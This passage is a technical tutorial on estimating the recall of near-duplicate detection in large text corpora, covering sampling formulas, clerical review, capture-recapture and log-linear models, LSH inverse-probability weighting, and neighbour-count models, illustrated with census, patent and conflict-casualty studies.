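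**List items.** If sampled item $s$ has $A_s$ copies in the corpus and the search found $B_s$ of them, recall over copies is the total of the $B_s$ divided by the total of the $A_s$. Copies of the same item tend to succeed or fail together, so the auditor must not treat them as independent. Binette and colleagues use a standard variance formula for such ratios. For a sample of $n$ items that is small relative to the list, it is

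$$\hat V = \hat R^2\,\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left(\frac{A_s}{\bar A}-\frac{B_s}{\bar B}\right)^2$$

where $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are the averages per item. Suppose 400 of the 500 items have no copies, 90 have 10 copies each, and 10 have 110 copies each. The search finds nine of every ten copies of the less common items but only half the copies of the common ones.

| Items | Copies of each | Found of each | Total copies | Total found |
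|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 900 | 810 |
| 10 | 110 | 55 | 1,100 | 550 |
| 500 | | | 2,000 | 1,360 |

Recall is 68%, and the formula gives a 95% margin of 6.5 points. The margin would be about 2 points if the 2,000 copies were independent, but more than half of them belong to only ten items.

**Documents.** In a search of the corpus against itself, large groups of copies enter the sample more often than small ones. The PatentsView evaluation, in which Binette and colleagues sampled patents and recovered all the patents of each inventor, corrects for this. Let $c_i$ be the size of the true group that contains sampled document $i$, and $f_i$ the number of pairs within that group that the search linked. With equal selection probabilities, pair recall is

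$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_i f_i/c_i}{\sum_i (c_i-1)/2}$$

The denominator follows from the numerator because a group of $c_i$ documents has $c_i(c_i-1)/2$ pairs, and dividing by $c_i$ leaves $(c_i-1)/2$. If some documents are more likely to be selected than others, the auditor also divides both terms for each document by its probability of selection. The auditor can then sample more heavily from sources that seem to contain many copies, but a match from a lightly sampled source can dominate the estimate, as it can when sampling pairs.

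A corpus of six documents shows why the correction matters. It has one group of four copies, three of which the search linked together, and one group of two, which it linked correctly. The search found 3 + 1 = 4 of the 6 + 1 = 7 pairs, a recall of 57%. Averaging the weighted terms over all the documents also gives 4/7. Without dividing by group size, the result would be 14/26, or 54%, because the larger group would count four times and the smaller one twice. The error is much bigger when group sizes range from two to thousands.

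For PatentsView, a sample of 100 inventors was enough to estimate pair recall with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. A web corpus may require a far larger sample. Binette and colleagues warn that their estimators perform worse when a few groups are extremely large, as happens on the web.

The rule of three is also much more useful for documents than for pairs. Suppose an auditor compares 500 random documents with all 5 billion and finds that the search flagged every one that has a near-duplicate. With 95% confidence, the documents it should have flagged but didn't are at most 3/500, or 0.6%, of the corpus. If the search correctly flagged 20% of the corpus, its recall over documents is at least 20/20.6, or 97%. If the auditor instead checked 500 random pairs and found no missed matches, the same rule would allow up to $7.5 \times 10^{16}$ missed matches in the corpus.

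This works only when near-duplicates are common. If the search had flagged 0.01% of the corpus, as it might when looking for leaked test questions, the same 500 documents would guarantee only that recall is at least 1.6%. For rare targets, the auditor should sample from the list of items instead of the corpus.

### Clerical review of scored pairs

Record-linkage teams often estimate recall by having clerks review pairs on both sides of the cut-off score. In *A Simple Sampling Method for Estimating the Accuracy*, Boyd, Guiver and colleagues sampled pairs from every score level, including those below the cut-off, and scaled up the clerks' decisions to the full set. On artificial data with known matches, the estimates were relatively close to the true precision and recall. The seven reviewers' estimates varied little, although the reviewers agreed only moderately on individual pairs (kappa 0.60).

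Pairs that blocking drops never receive a score, so they can't be sampled by score. Clerical review therefore estimates only the last factor in the recall formula, the share of matching candidate pairs that verification reports. It can't detect matches lost in blocking, however many pairs the clerks read. As Dasylva and Goussanou point out, measuring that loss requires a model of all the pairs, not just those that meet the blocking criteria.

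The study by Smith and colleagues shows how much easier the clerks' task is. They rematched the 2011 census of England and Wales with its follow-up survey, using postcodes for blocking, and compared the results with earlier clerical decisions. The program rejected about 4 million pairs at the scoring stage, of which 16,000, or 0.4%, were true matches. Finding 102 of these matches by random sampling would take about 25,500 labels, which is a lot of work but possible. The program had also made about 618,000 correct links, so it kept about 97.5% of the true matches it scored. But two records of the same person with different postcodes would not normally have been scored. Smith and colleagues also propose putting pairs that are very unlikely to match, such as a man's record and a woman's, in a stratum "never considered for sampling".

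Recent work makes clerical review cheaper but does not extend it to rejected pairs. Thomson and Wray (2026), in *Pilot Samples for Estimation of Linkage Error*, first label about 30 pairs per stratum to see where the error rates vary most. They then use Neyman allocation, which assigns labels in proportion to

$$N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where $N_h$ is the size of stratum $h$ and $p_h$ its error rate. For the same total effort, this reduced the margin of error from 0.93 to 0.85 percentage points, compared with assigning labels by stratum size alone. For the pairs that blocking rejected, the same procedure would backfire. Thirty pairs from a stratum with one match in 100 million will almost certainly include none, so the estimated $p_h$ is zero and the formula assigns that stratum no further labels. With the true rates from the DBLP example, it would assign more than 99% of the labels to the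 rejected pairs.

Combining pairs from several blocking schemes widens the pool but can still miss matches. *Evaluation of real-world referential and probabilistic patient matching* describes a test of matching algorithms on 47 million patient registration records. Five blocking schemes produced about 324 million pairs. The algorithms found another 6.5 million pairs outside those schemes and classified 93% of them as matches, so the schemes alone would have left out some 6 million likely matches. The researchers added these pairs and calculated performance on all 330.5 million. That is still about one in 3 million of the possible pairs, and matches that both the schemes and the algorithms missed could not lower the measured recall.

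An auditor of a web corpus can still use clerical review to estimate the recall of verification, but must multiply it by a separate estimate of blocking recall.

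## Estimating missed pairs from the overlap between searches

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed matches from the overlap between the matches that several searches have already found, so the auditor doesn't have to find missed matches one by one in a sample of rejected pairs. Ecologists use the method to estimate the size of animal populations. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked. In a corpus audit, each search corresponds to a catch and each match to a fish. The method needs little extra labelling, but it relies on assumptions that near-duplicate searches usually violate.

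### The two-search estimate

Suppose one search finds $n_1$ matches, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same. The first search found a share $m/n_2$ of the second one's matches. If it is equally good at finding all the others, this share is its recall over pairs. Its recall is also $n_1/N$, where $N$ is the unknown total, so

$$\frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{m}{n_2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

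If the searches find 600 and 500 matches, with 300 in common, the estimated total is 1,000. Together they found 800 different matches, so an estimated 200 are missing and their combined recall is 80%.

Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker (2023), in *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation*, list four assumptions behind the formula. In a corpus audit they mean the following:

- **The set of matches does not change.** If a developer deletes duplicates after the first pass, the second pass cannot find them again. Each pass must search the whole corpus and record every match it finds, including those that an earlier pass found.
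- **The auditor can tell when two searches found the same match.** This is often the hardest condition in population statistics. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) is about what to do when it fails. In a corpus audit it is easy to meet, because every document has an identifier.
- **Every match has the same chance of being found.** Zult and colleagues add that this needs to hold in only one of the two searches.
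- **The searches are independent.** Finding a match in one search must not change its chance of being found in the other.

We can combine the last two assumptions in one formula. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the chances that the first and second search find match $i$, and let a bar mean the average over all matches. If the searches are independent for each match, then in a large corpus

$$\hat N \approx N \times \frac{\bar p\,\bar q}{\overline{pq}}$$

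The estimate is correct if $p$ and $q$ are uncorrelated. If matches that are easy for one search to find are also easy for the other, the overlap is too large, the estimated total is too small, and recall looks too high. This is likely when both searches look for shared wording. Comparing a random sample of documents with the whole corpus, as the previous section suggested, avoids this bias because every match has the same chance of being found, so $q$ is constant and cannot correlate with $p$.

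Two searches can also be negatively dependent, which makes the estimated total too high. For example, if one search compares pages on the same website and the other compares pages on different websites, the searches will have no matches in common and the estimate will be infinite.

False matches also push the estimate up. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, which counts how often one part of the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses another. They had a complete list of uses from the compiled files, and used the two-search formula to combine it with the results of different text searches. A simple text search with 82% precision gave 1.22 times the true total, and a better one with 87% precision gave 1.14 times the true total. The researchers point out that these factors follow from algebra.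 If one list is complete and correct, the estimate is the true total divided by the other list's precision, whatever its recall.

If both searches report false matches, but never the same ones, the estimate is too high by a factor of $1/(P_1P_2)$, where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are their precisions. If each search has 90% precision, the estimate is 23% too high. An auditor should remove false matches before calculating the overlap.

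Chance alone also makes the formula overestimate slightly when the overlap is small. The usual correction, due to Chapman, is

$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1$$

Zult and colleagues simulated two searches that found 50% and 20% of a true total of 100. The uncorrected formula's estimates averaged 105.3, and Chapman's averaged 100.1. With a true total of 10,000, the uncorrected average was within 0.2% of the truth. Chance is therefore a minor problem in a large corpus unless the searches have very few matches in common.

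### Log-linear models for several passes

With only two searches, nothing in the data shows whether they are dependent. A third search provides some evidence. Three searches sort the matches into eight cells, according to which searches found them. The auditor can count the matches in every cell except the one for matches that no search found.

A log-linear model describes the logarithm of each cell's expected count as a sum of terms. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal 1 if the first, second and third pass found a match, and 0 if not. Then

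$$\log E[n_{abc}] = \lambda + \lambda_1 a + \lambda_2 b + \lambda_3 c + \lambda_{12}ab + \lambda_{13}ac + \lambda_{23}bc$$

The terms with one index let the passes differ in recall. The terms with two indices, called interactions, let two passes find the same matches more or less often than by chance. The auditor fits the model to the seven known counts and uses it to predict the eighth, $n_{000}$.

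A complete model would have one more term, $\lambda_{123}abc$, but seven counts cannot determine eight terms. The usual solution is to set this three-way interaction to zero, which gives

$$\hat n_{000} = \frac{n_{111}\,n_{100}\,n_{010}\,n_{001}}{n_{110}\,n_{101}\,n_{011}}$$

This assumes that the first two passes are related in the same way among the matches the third pass missed as among those it found. $K$ passes give $2^K - 1$ known counts, and the standard assumption is that the interaction among all $K$ passes is zero.

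Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, stress that the data cannot test this assumption, because it concerns the cases that every list missed. They estimated civilian deaths in the 1999 Kosovo war from four lists that together named 4,400 victims. The standard assumption gave a total of 16,941. They found it more plausible, given how interviewers had compiled the lists, that two of them were independent, and that assumption gave 9,691.

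*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) reports an even wider range of estimates. Three official lists named 192,551 people in England with serious drug problems. The standard three-list model gave a total of 927,000, more than three times the previously published estimate. Three other models with different interactions gave 288,000, 373,000 and 404,000. All four models reproduced the seven known counts exactly, so no test of fit could distinguish between them.

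Jones and colleagues attribute part of the problem to referrals, where one agency sends people to another. A person who is on both lists because of a referral has been found only once. The same thing happens in a corpus audit if one pass takes its candidates from another, so that pass cannot serve as a second catch. An example is a neural network that rechecks the pairs MinHash selected.

Using more passes creates other problems. Each added pass doubles the number of cells, many of which may be nearly empty. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) reports that standard log-linear models need at least one case in every observable cell and cannot account for cases with unequal chances of being found. Analysts also tend to try many models and report an interval only for the one they choose. In *Bootstrapping Multiple Systems Estimates to Account for Model Selection*,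 Silverman, Chan and Vincent (2023) warn that these intervals are too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty in choosing a model.

An auditor can show how much depends on the assumption by varying it. For two searches, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues' version of this uses a number $\xi$, which compares the odds that the first search finds a match the second missed with the odds that it finds a match the second found. The estimated number of missed matches is

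$$\hat n_{00} = \frac{n_{10}\,n_{01}}{\xi\,n_{11}}$$

If the searches are independent, $\xi = 1$. In the example with 600 and 500 matches, this gives an estimate of 200 missed matches and a combined recall of 80%. With $\xi = 0.5$, the estimate is 400 missed matches and 67% recall, and with $\xi = 0.25$, it is 800 missed matches and 50% recall.

### Winkler's test on 606,411 known matches

Winkler tested the log-linear method on data whose true matches were already known. Clerks and field workers had linked the 2000 US census to a follow-up survey of about 750,000 people and identified 606,411 true matches. Winkler applied eleven blocking rules to the same files and counted the known matches that each rule kept. All eleven together missed 1,350 matches, while the best five missed 1,966.

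| Records become candidates if they agree on | Matches kept | Share of all matches |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code, first letter of surname | 546,648 | 90.1% |
| First three letters of surname and of first name | 522,584 | 86.2% |
| ZIP code, house number | 514,572 | 84.9% |
| Telephone number | 461,491 | 76.1% |
| Start of ZIP code, day and month of birth | 434,518 | 71.7% |

These five rules are far from independent. If they were independent, the share of matches missed by all five would be the product of their miss rates, about 0.014%, or 85 matches. The true number is 23 times as high. Some of the rules use the same fields, so one wrong ZIP code can make several of them miss the same match. Typing errors also tend to occur together. Some of the hardest matches were children listed under different surnames in the two files, with the date of birth missing from one file and the street address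 missing from the other.

Winkler fitted log-linear models to the overlaps between the five rules. The best model, which included interactions among up to four rules, fitted the observed counts well but predicted 4,540 missed matches, 2.3 times the true number. No model based on only four of the five rules fitted well.

This error is too large to be due to chance. Winkler gives a lower bound of 4,690 and an upper bound of 170,485 for the variance of the estimate, and expects the actual variance to be close to the upper bound. The electronic text follows these figures with "682" and "4132", which look like standard errors but are almost certainly 68² and 413² with the superscripts lost. The squares are 4,624 and 170,569, nearly equal to the two variances. The larger standard error is therefore about 413, and the estimate is

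$$\frac{4{,}540 - 1{,}966}{413} \approx 6.2$$

standard errors above the truth. With the smaller standard error, the gap would be about 38.

Winkler had reason to expect the opposite error, because correlated typing errors make the two-search formula's estimate too low. But a log-linear model with interactions adjusts for dependence, and it can overcorrect.

An invented example with three passes shows how. Each row of the table describes a corpus with 1,000 matches, some easy to find and some hard. The passes are independent within each kind. The last column gives the result of applying the standard three-pass formula to the expected counts.

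| Matches, and each pass's chance of finding them | All three passes | Each combination of exactly two | Each pass alone | Truly missed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 at 90%, 100 at 30% | 659 | 79 | 23 | 35 | 16 |
| 500 at 90%, 500 at 50% | 427 | 103 | 67 | 63 | 118 |

In both corpora, the passes tend to miss the same matches. Using only two passes would give totals of 956 and 925, both too low. The three-pass model gives less than half the true number of missed matches in the first corpus and nearly twice the true number in the second. Whether this estimate is too high or too low depends on the number and difficulty of the hard matches, which the auditor does not know.

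This may be what happened in Winkler's test, although the published counts are not detailed enough to confirm it. Sparse data may have contributed too. Winkler had trouble finding sets of five rules that left no cell empty, and a model with many interactions can depend heavily on cells with only a few matches. The clerks and field workers may also have missed some matches, but they would have had to miss more than 2,500 to account for the whole difference.

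As a check, Winkler repeated the analysis with five entirely different rules and again estimated 4,500 to 5,500 missed matches. The agreement only weakly supports the first estimate, because the same typing errors affect both sets of rules and both models depend on the same kind of assumption.

The error looks much smaller when expressed as recall. The five rules kept 99.7% of the known matches, and the model's estimate implies 99.3%. Winkler called the results promising, and they are for census files, but they are less reassuring for an audit of a web corpus. If a search finds 60% of all matches and the model overstates the number of missed matches by the same factor of 2.3, the estimated recall will be 39%.

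Winkler also knew which candidate pairs were matches, whereas an auditor usually has to decide this pair by pair. Dasylva, Goussanou and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the probabilistic method of record linkage*, consider that step prohibitively expensive for files with millions of records. They also say that the two-search version needs two blocking rules that are independent for true matches, and that such rules usually don't exist.

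### Why two hash tables underestimate the total

Two LSH runs with different hash functions are both more likely to find the more similar pairs, so, as shown earlier, their results overlap more than those of independent searches would. The two-search formula therefore underestimates the total number of near-duplicate pairs.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 matching pairs with a similarity of 0.95 and 1,000 with a similarity of 0.80. Each search uses a single hash table with 8 MinHash values. A table finds a pair of similarity $s$ with probability $s^8$, which is 0.663 for the more similar pairs and 0.168 for the others.

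| Similarity | Matches | Expected in each table | Expected in both tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 663 | 440 |
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 168 | 28 |
| Total | 2,000 | 831 | 468 |

The two-search estimate is

$$\hat N = \frac{831 \times 831}{468} \approx 1{,}475$$

instead of 2,000. Together the tables find 1,194 different pairs, so their true recall is 60%, but the auditor would calculate 81%. The value of $\xi$ that would correct the estimate is about 0.35. A larger corpus would not help, because the bias comes from the mix of similarities.

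The size of the bias follows from the formula given earlier. When both searches find each match with the same probability $p$, the formula becomes

$$\frac{\hat N}{N} \approx \frac{(\bar p)^2}{\overline{p^2}}$$

This ratio is 1 if every match has the same probability of being found and less than 1 otherwise. A recall estimate from two runs of the same LSH search will therefore always be too high if the true matches differ in similarity.

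A third table and a log-linear model reduce the bias but do not remove it. With all three two-way interactions, the model estimates the total at about 1,797.

False matches can hide the underestimate by pushing the figure back up. If each table's results had a precision of 86% and the tables shared no false matches, the estimate would rise from 1,475 to about 1,995, which would be almost correct only because the two errors happened to cancel.

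If the auditor knows the similarity of every pair found, they can correct the estimate by applying the two-search formula separately at each similarity. This gives $663^2/440 \approx 1{,}000$ and $168^2/28 \approx 1{,}000$, the correct totals. The correction works because pairs with the same similarity have the same chance of being found. But the auditor can already calculate that chance from the LSH settings, so they don't need to estimate it from the overlap.

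### Weighting each match by its chance of being found

If a search had a 1 in 3 chance of finding a pair, then each such pair it found stands for about three in the corpus. Survey statisticians use this idea when some people are more likely than others to enter a sample. *Adaptive Threshold Sampling* (2017) gives the general formula, known as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. For counting matches with LSH, it is

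$$\hat N = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{1}{\pi_i}, \qquad \pi_i = 1 - (1 - s_i^r)^b$$

where $S$ is the set of matches among the candidate pairs, $s_i$ is the similarity of pair $i$, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of becoming a candidate with $b$ bands of $r$ values. A match enters the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and then adds $1/\pi_i$, so it contributes exactly 1 on average. The importance sampling of labels described earlier uses the same kind of weight, but there the auditor chooses the probabilities, and here the hash functions have already done the sampling.

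Applied to the two tables in the example, the estimator recovers the full total in expectation.

| Similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate | Expected found | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.887 | 887 | 1.13 | 1,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.307 | 307 | 3.25 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 1,194 | | 2,000 |

If the search finds or misses each pair independently, the variance is the sum of $(1-\pi_i)/\pi_i$ over all the matches. Here it is about 2,381, which gives a standard error of 49, or 2.4% of the total.

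The method also does reasonably well on the heavily edited corpus from the section on blocking design, where 26 bands of 11 kept only 357 of 1,000 matches. Under the same independence assumption, the weighted total would be 1,000 with a standard error of about 74, so an auditor would estimate recall at 36%, give or take about five points. Averaging the LSH curve over the found pairs alone gave 66%.

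Spring and Shrivastava (2017), in *A New Unbiased and Efficient Class of LSH-Based Samplers and Estimators*, developed this weighting for language models, where turning word scores into probabilities requires a sum over the whole vocabulary. To estimate that sum, they used LSH to pick about 200 of 10,000 words and weighted each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. A model trained this way reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 98.8, compared with 91.8 for the exact sum and 524.3 for 200 words chosen uniformly at random.

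That problem suits LSH better than counting matches. LSH is most likely to pick the words that contribute most to the sum, so missing the others does little harm. In a count of matches, a heavily edited copy contributes as much as a lightly edited one but is much harder to find. The weights are valid in both cases, but the count will be less precise. Using them to measure recall on a web corpus is an extrapolation that has not been tested in published work.

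The auditor needs a record of every candidate pair, made before verification, with its exact similarity computed from the shingles that the program hashed. Similarities estimated from the MinHash signatures are unsuitable because a pair becomes a candidate only if its signatures agree on a whole band, so the estimates for candidates tend to be too high. Pipelines that save only the final clusters or deletions do not provide enough information.

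Weighting cannot account for the pairs described earlier that could never become candidates. Verification can exclude more pairs. If the program discards every pair with a similarity below 0.8 before recording it, the weighted total covers only matches at 0.8 or higher. Random sharding is easier to correct for. If two documents had a 1 in 32 chance of being in the same shard, the auditor can multiply each weight by 32, although this makes the standard error much larger.

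Matches with low similarity can have very large weights. With 26 bands of 11, a match with a similarity of 0.6 has a weight of 11, and one with a similarity of 0.3 has a weight of about 22,000. If a corpus has 1,000 matches at 0.3, the search will find none of them about 96% of the time, and the estimate for that group will be zero. Otherwise it will usually find one, and the estimate will be about 22,000. The estimator is unbiased, but no single estimate will be close to 1,000. A sensible precaution is to choose a minimum similarity in advance, report the estimate only for matches above it, and state that the rest are excluded.

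Large weights also magnify labelling errors. Most candidates with low similarity are not matches, and each one that a judge wrongly accepts at a similarity of 0.6 adds 11 to the total. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the candidates with the largest weights.

**Shared hash functions.** Every document passes through the same hash functions, so the search can find or miss many pairs together. Suppose a news story exists in two versions with a similarity of 0.80, and 50 websites carry each version with only trivial differences, giving 2,500 matching pairs between the versions. The two tables in the example will find nearly all of these pairs with probability 0.31, and nearly none otherwise. The estimate for this group will therefore be about 8,100 or about zero. It still averages 2,500, but the standard error calculated by assuming independent pairs would be about 75, while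 the true standard error is about 3,750.

The variance formula in Spring and Shrivastava's paper includes a term for such correlations, which they expected to be negative, and therefore helpful, in their application. But the correlations can be strongly positive in a corpus with large groups of copies. An auditor can measure their effect by repeating the search several times with new hash functions and comparing the estimates. Reporting large groups separately also helps.

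The method requires a random search with known probabilities. A rule such as "compare pages with the same web address" finds the same pairs every time, so its matches have no weights. The auditor can still estimate the rule's recall by adding up the weights of the LSH matches that the rule also found and dividing by the weighted LSH total. This estimate covers only matches that LSH had a chance of finding.

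### Estimating the number of unique documents

*Unique Entity Estimation with Application to the Syrian Conflict* (Chen, Shrivastava and Steorts, 2017) used a related method to count people instead of pairs. Databases from four organisations held 354,996 records of deaths in the Syrian war between March 2011 and April 2014, and many people were recorded more than once under different spellings or dates. The researchers wanted to know how many different people the records described, without comparing all 63 billion pairs of records.

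They treated LSH as a way of sampling links between records of the same person. If LSH finds each link with probability $p$, a person with two records appears as a linked pair with probability $p$ and otherwise as two separate people. Counting the groups LSH produces therefore overestimates the number of people by a predictable amount.

Take 1,000 records that describe 800 people, of whom 600 have one record each and 200 have two. With $p = 0.8$, the search is expected to link 160 of the 200 pairs. The other 40 people appear as 80 single records, so there seem to be 680 single records and 160 pairs, or 840 people. To correct this, the estimator counts each linked pair as $(2p-1)/p = 0.75$ of a person:

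$$680 + 0.75 \times 160 = 800$$

A person with three records can appear as one group, as a pair and a single record, or as three single records. Chen and colleagues work out the probability of each outcome and arrive at

$$\hat n = n'_1 + \frac{2p-1}{p}\,n'_2 + \frac{1-6p(1-p)^2}{p^2(3-2p)}\,n'_3 + \sum_{i \ge 4} n'_i$$

where $n'_i$ is the number of observed groups with $i$ records. They assume that groups of four or more stay whole, because many links hold them together.

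For the Syrian data, LSH with 10 tables of 15 hashes selected 452,728 pairs in about two minutes. A classifier trained on pairs labelled by five experts then identified the matches among them. LSH had selected 83% of the known matches in the labelled data, so the researchers estimated $p$ at 0.83. The resulting estimate was 191,874 different people, with a standard error of 1,772. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group had matched the records by hand and arrived at 191,369. The two figures are not fully independent, because the classifier was trained on that group's labels.

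The method was also accurate on 324,074 North Carolina voter records for which the true number of people is known. It came within about 0.3% of that number after examining roughly 0.01% of the pairs. Uniform random sampling of the same number of pairs found no matches, so it gave no usable estimate.

In a corpus audit, the same calculation would estimate the number of unique documents. Subtracting that estimate from the total number of documents gives the number of surplus documents. In the example with 1,000 records, 200 are surplus and the search linked 160 of them, a recall of 80%.

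But the method takes $p$, the blocking recall over pairs, as an input, so an auditor can use it to convert a known pair recall into a count of unique documents but not to estimate the pair recall itself. If the labelled matches are easier to find than the rest, $p$ will be too high. Using 0.9 instead of 0.8 in the example would give 822 people and lose more than half of the correction. The published standard error treats $p$ as known, so it does not include this uncertainty.

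The assumption about large groups also holds less well in web corpora. In a corpus divided at random into 32 shards, a group of four copies stays whole only if all four fall into the same shard, a 1 in 32,768 chance. The estimator would count the fragments as separate documents and greatly overstate the number of unique documents.

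## Estimating missed pairs from how many neighbours each document has

Capture-recapture needs at least two passes and a way to tell which of the pairs found are matches. Dasylva and Goussanou estimate blocking recall from a single pass without labelled pairs, using only the number of candidate pairs each record belongs to. Their method assumes that every record has exactly one match. This is reasonable for a population register but a poor assumption for the web, so I expect the method to help corpus auditors only in special cases.

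### One match and some chance neighbours

Suppose an agency links a file of people to a register that lists everyone in the country once. A register record is a neighbour of a file record if blocking makes the two a candidate pair. Perfect blocking would give each file record exactly one neighbour, its match. Real blocking misses some matches and adds some chance neighbours, such as people with similar names.

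A record with no neighbours has certainly lost its match. A record with one neighbour is ambiguous, because the neighbour could be the match or a stranger. To resolve this, the model makes two assumptions about a record's neighbour count $n$:

- Blocking keeps the match with probability $p$, which adds 1 or 0 to the count.
- Each of the other $N-1$ register records becomes a neighbour with a small probability $\lambda/(N-1)$. The number of chance neighbours then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, with mean $\lambda$.

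The average count is therefore $p + \lambda$. A record has no neighbours only if blocking dropped its match and let in no strangers, so

$$P(n = 0) = (1-p)\,e^{-\lambda}$$

The auditor can observe both quantities and solve for $p$, the blocking recall. The missed share is $1-p$. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* traces this simple version to Blakely and Salmond (2002).

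### A worked example with 63,155 job applicants

Dasylva and Goussanou tested the method on accounts people opened to apply for Canadian government jobs. They chose 63,155 people with two accounts each and split each person's accounts between two files. Two accounts became a candidate pair if they had the same partial birth date and their given names or surnames sounded alike. An identity number, which the model did not use, showed which pairs were true matches.

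Blocking produced 69,783 candidate pairs, and 1,659 records had no neighbours. Dividing both by 63,155 gives

$$p + \lambda = 1.105, \qquad (1-p)\,e^{-\lambda} = 0.0263$$

From the first equation, $\lambda = 0.105 + (1-p)$. Substituting this into the second gives

$$(1-p)\,e^{-(1-p)} = 0.0263 \times e^{0.105} \approx 0.0292$$

The solution is $1-p \approx 0.030$, with $\lambda \approx 0.135$. Blocking had actually lost 1,784 matches, a share of 0.028.

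This result makes the model look better than it is. Of the 1,784 lost matches, 1,659 are visible without a model because their records have no neighbours. The model is needed only to estimate how many more lost matches have records with a neighbour by chance. Its estimate is about 240, and the true number is 125.

The overestimate arises because the model gives every record the same expected number of chance neighbours. In these data, records that had lost their match had 0.076 chance neighbours on average, while the others had 0.135. A misspelled name or wrong date may resemble fewer other people's details.

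The full set of counts shows another problem.

| Neighbours | Records observed | Records predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,659 | 1,659 |
| 1 | 53,951 | 53,744 |
| 2 | 6,875 | 7,241 |
| 3 | 603 | 489 |
| 4 | 62 | 22 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

More records have three or more neighbours than the model predicts, probably because some names are much more common than others.

### Letting records differ

To allow for this, Dasylva and Goussanou divide the records into $G$ classes, each with its own values of $p$ and $\lambda$. A class might correspond roughly to people with common names, but the auditor doesn't have to say who belongs to it. If a share $\alpha_g$ of the records is in class $g$, the missed share is

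$$1 - \sum_{g=1}^{G} \alpha_g\, p_g$$

They fit the model by expectation-maximization, which starts from a guess at the parameters and repeats two steps. In the expectation step, the program uses the current guess to calculate how likely each record is to belong to each class, and how likely its match is to be among its neighbours. For a record in class $g$ with $n$ neighbours, the second probability is

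$$\frac{p_g\, n}{p_g\, n + (1-p_g)\,\lambda_g}$$

With the one-class values above, this probability is 99.6% for a record with one neighbour. In the maximization step, the program averages these probabilities over the records to get new values of $\alpha_g$, $p_g$ and $\lambda_g$. It stops when the values barely change.

| Classes | Estimated missed share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.01% |
| 2 | 2.98% |
| 3 | 3.03% |
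| True value | 2.82% |

The extra classes made almost no difference here. Dasylva and Goussanou prefer two classes because that estimate is closest to the true value, which an auditor would not know. The usual substitute is to choose the number of classes with the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. A three-class model has eight free parameters, which is a lot to estimate from six counts.

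The number of classes matters more when records differ more. In an earlier paper, Dasylva and colleagues simulated 32,000 people, some of whom had much more distinctive records than others. The estimate of $p$ was on average 41% too low with one class and 3% too high with two.

The same paper includes a harder test on real data from two government files that listed the same 23.9 million people. The average record had 3.3 chance neighbours, so a record that had lost its match would often still have neighbours. Blocking had lost 15.8% of the matches, and the estimates ranged from 15.0% with 13 classes to 13.5% with 16. A statistical test favoured 15 classes, which gave an estimate of 13.6%, with a 95% interval from 9.5% to 16.2%.

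These estimates used the neighbour counts of only 895 records. The researchers kept the sample small because the counts of different records are correlated, but are nearly independent in a small random sample from a large file. A small sample also suits a large corpus, since the program has to find candidates for only a few hundred documents. The drawback is a wide interval, of almost seven points.

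*Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (2007), a US Census Bureau report, argues that estimating both false matches and missed matches is likely impossible without training data. I don't think the neighbour model refutes this, because it relies on knowing that every record has exactly one match, and that information about the true matches takes the place of training data.

### What goes wrong on web text

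The method assumes that every record in the file has a match in the register (complete coverage), that neither the file nor the register contains duplicates, and that each blocking decision depends only on the two records compared. The Poisson count also requires chance neighbours to occur independently. The checks below test these assumptions for web corpora by reasoning from the model, using invented numbers.

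An item with no copy in the corpus usually has no neighbours, so it looks the same as an item that lost its match in blocking. If a share $c$ of the items has a match, the fitted $p$ is $c$ times the blocking recall, or $0.95c$ when blocking recall is 95%.

| Items with a match in the corpus | Fitted $p$ | Apparent missed share | True missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.950 | 5% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.941 | 6% | 5% |
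| 90% | 0.855 | 14.5% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.475 | 52.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.190 | 81% | 5% |

The mistake doesn't show in the neighbour counts, because a search with 95% recall and 50% coverage produces the same distribution of counts as one with 47.5% recall and complete coverage. For a list of benchmark questions, most of which may never have leaked, the method would therefore mainly measure how many had leaked.

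The model allows for only one match per item, so when an item has several copies, it treats the extra ones as chance neighbours. Suppose every item has three copies, blocking keeps each independently with probability 0.6, and there are no chance neighbours. Items then have 1.8 neighbours on average, and $0.4^3 = 6.4\%$ of them have none. From these figures, the one-class equations give a missed share of 17%, which is wrong both for matching pairs, of which blocking lost 40%, and for items, of which 6.4% lost every copy.

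Web pages built from the same template can all become neighbours of one another. Suppose every page has one match and blocking keeps 90% of these matches. Suppose also that 5% of pages use a popular template and have 20 chance neighbours each, while the rest have none. The average neighbour count is then 1.9, and 9.5% of pages have no neighbours. The one-class estimate of the missed share is 32%, while the true share is 10%.

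An auditor can detect this problem from the variance of the counts. Under the one-class model, the variance is smaller than the mean by exactly $p^2$. In the template example, the variance is about 19, ten times the mean.

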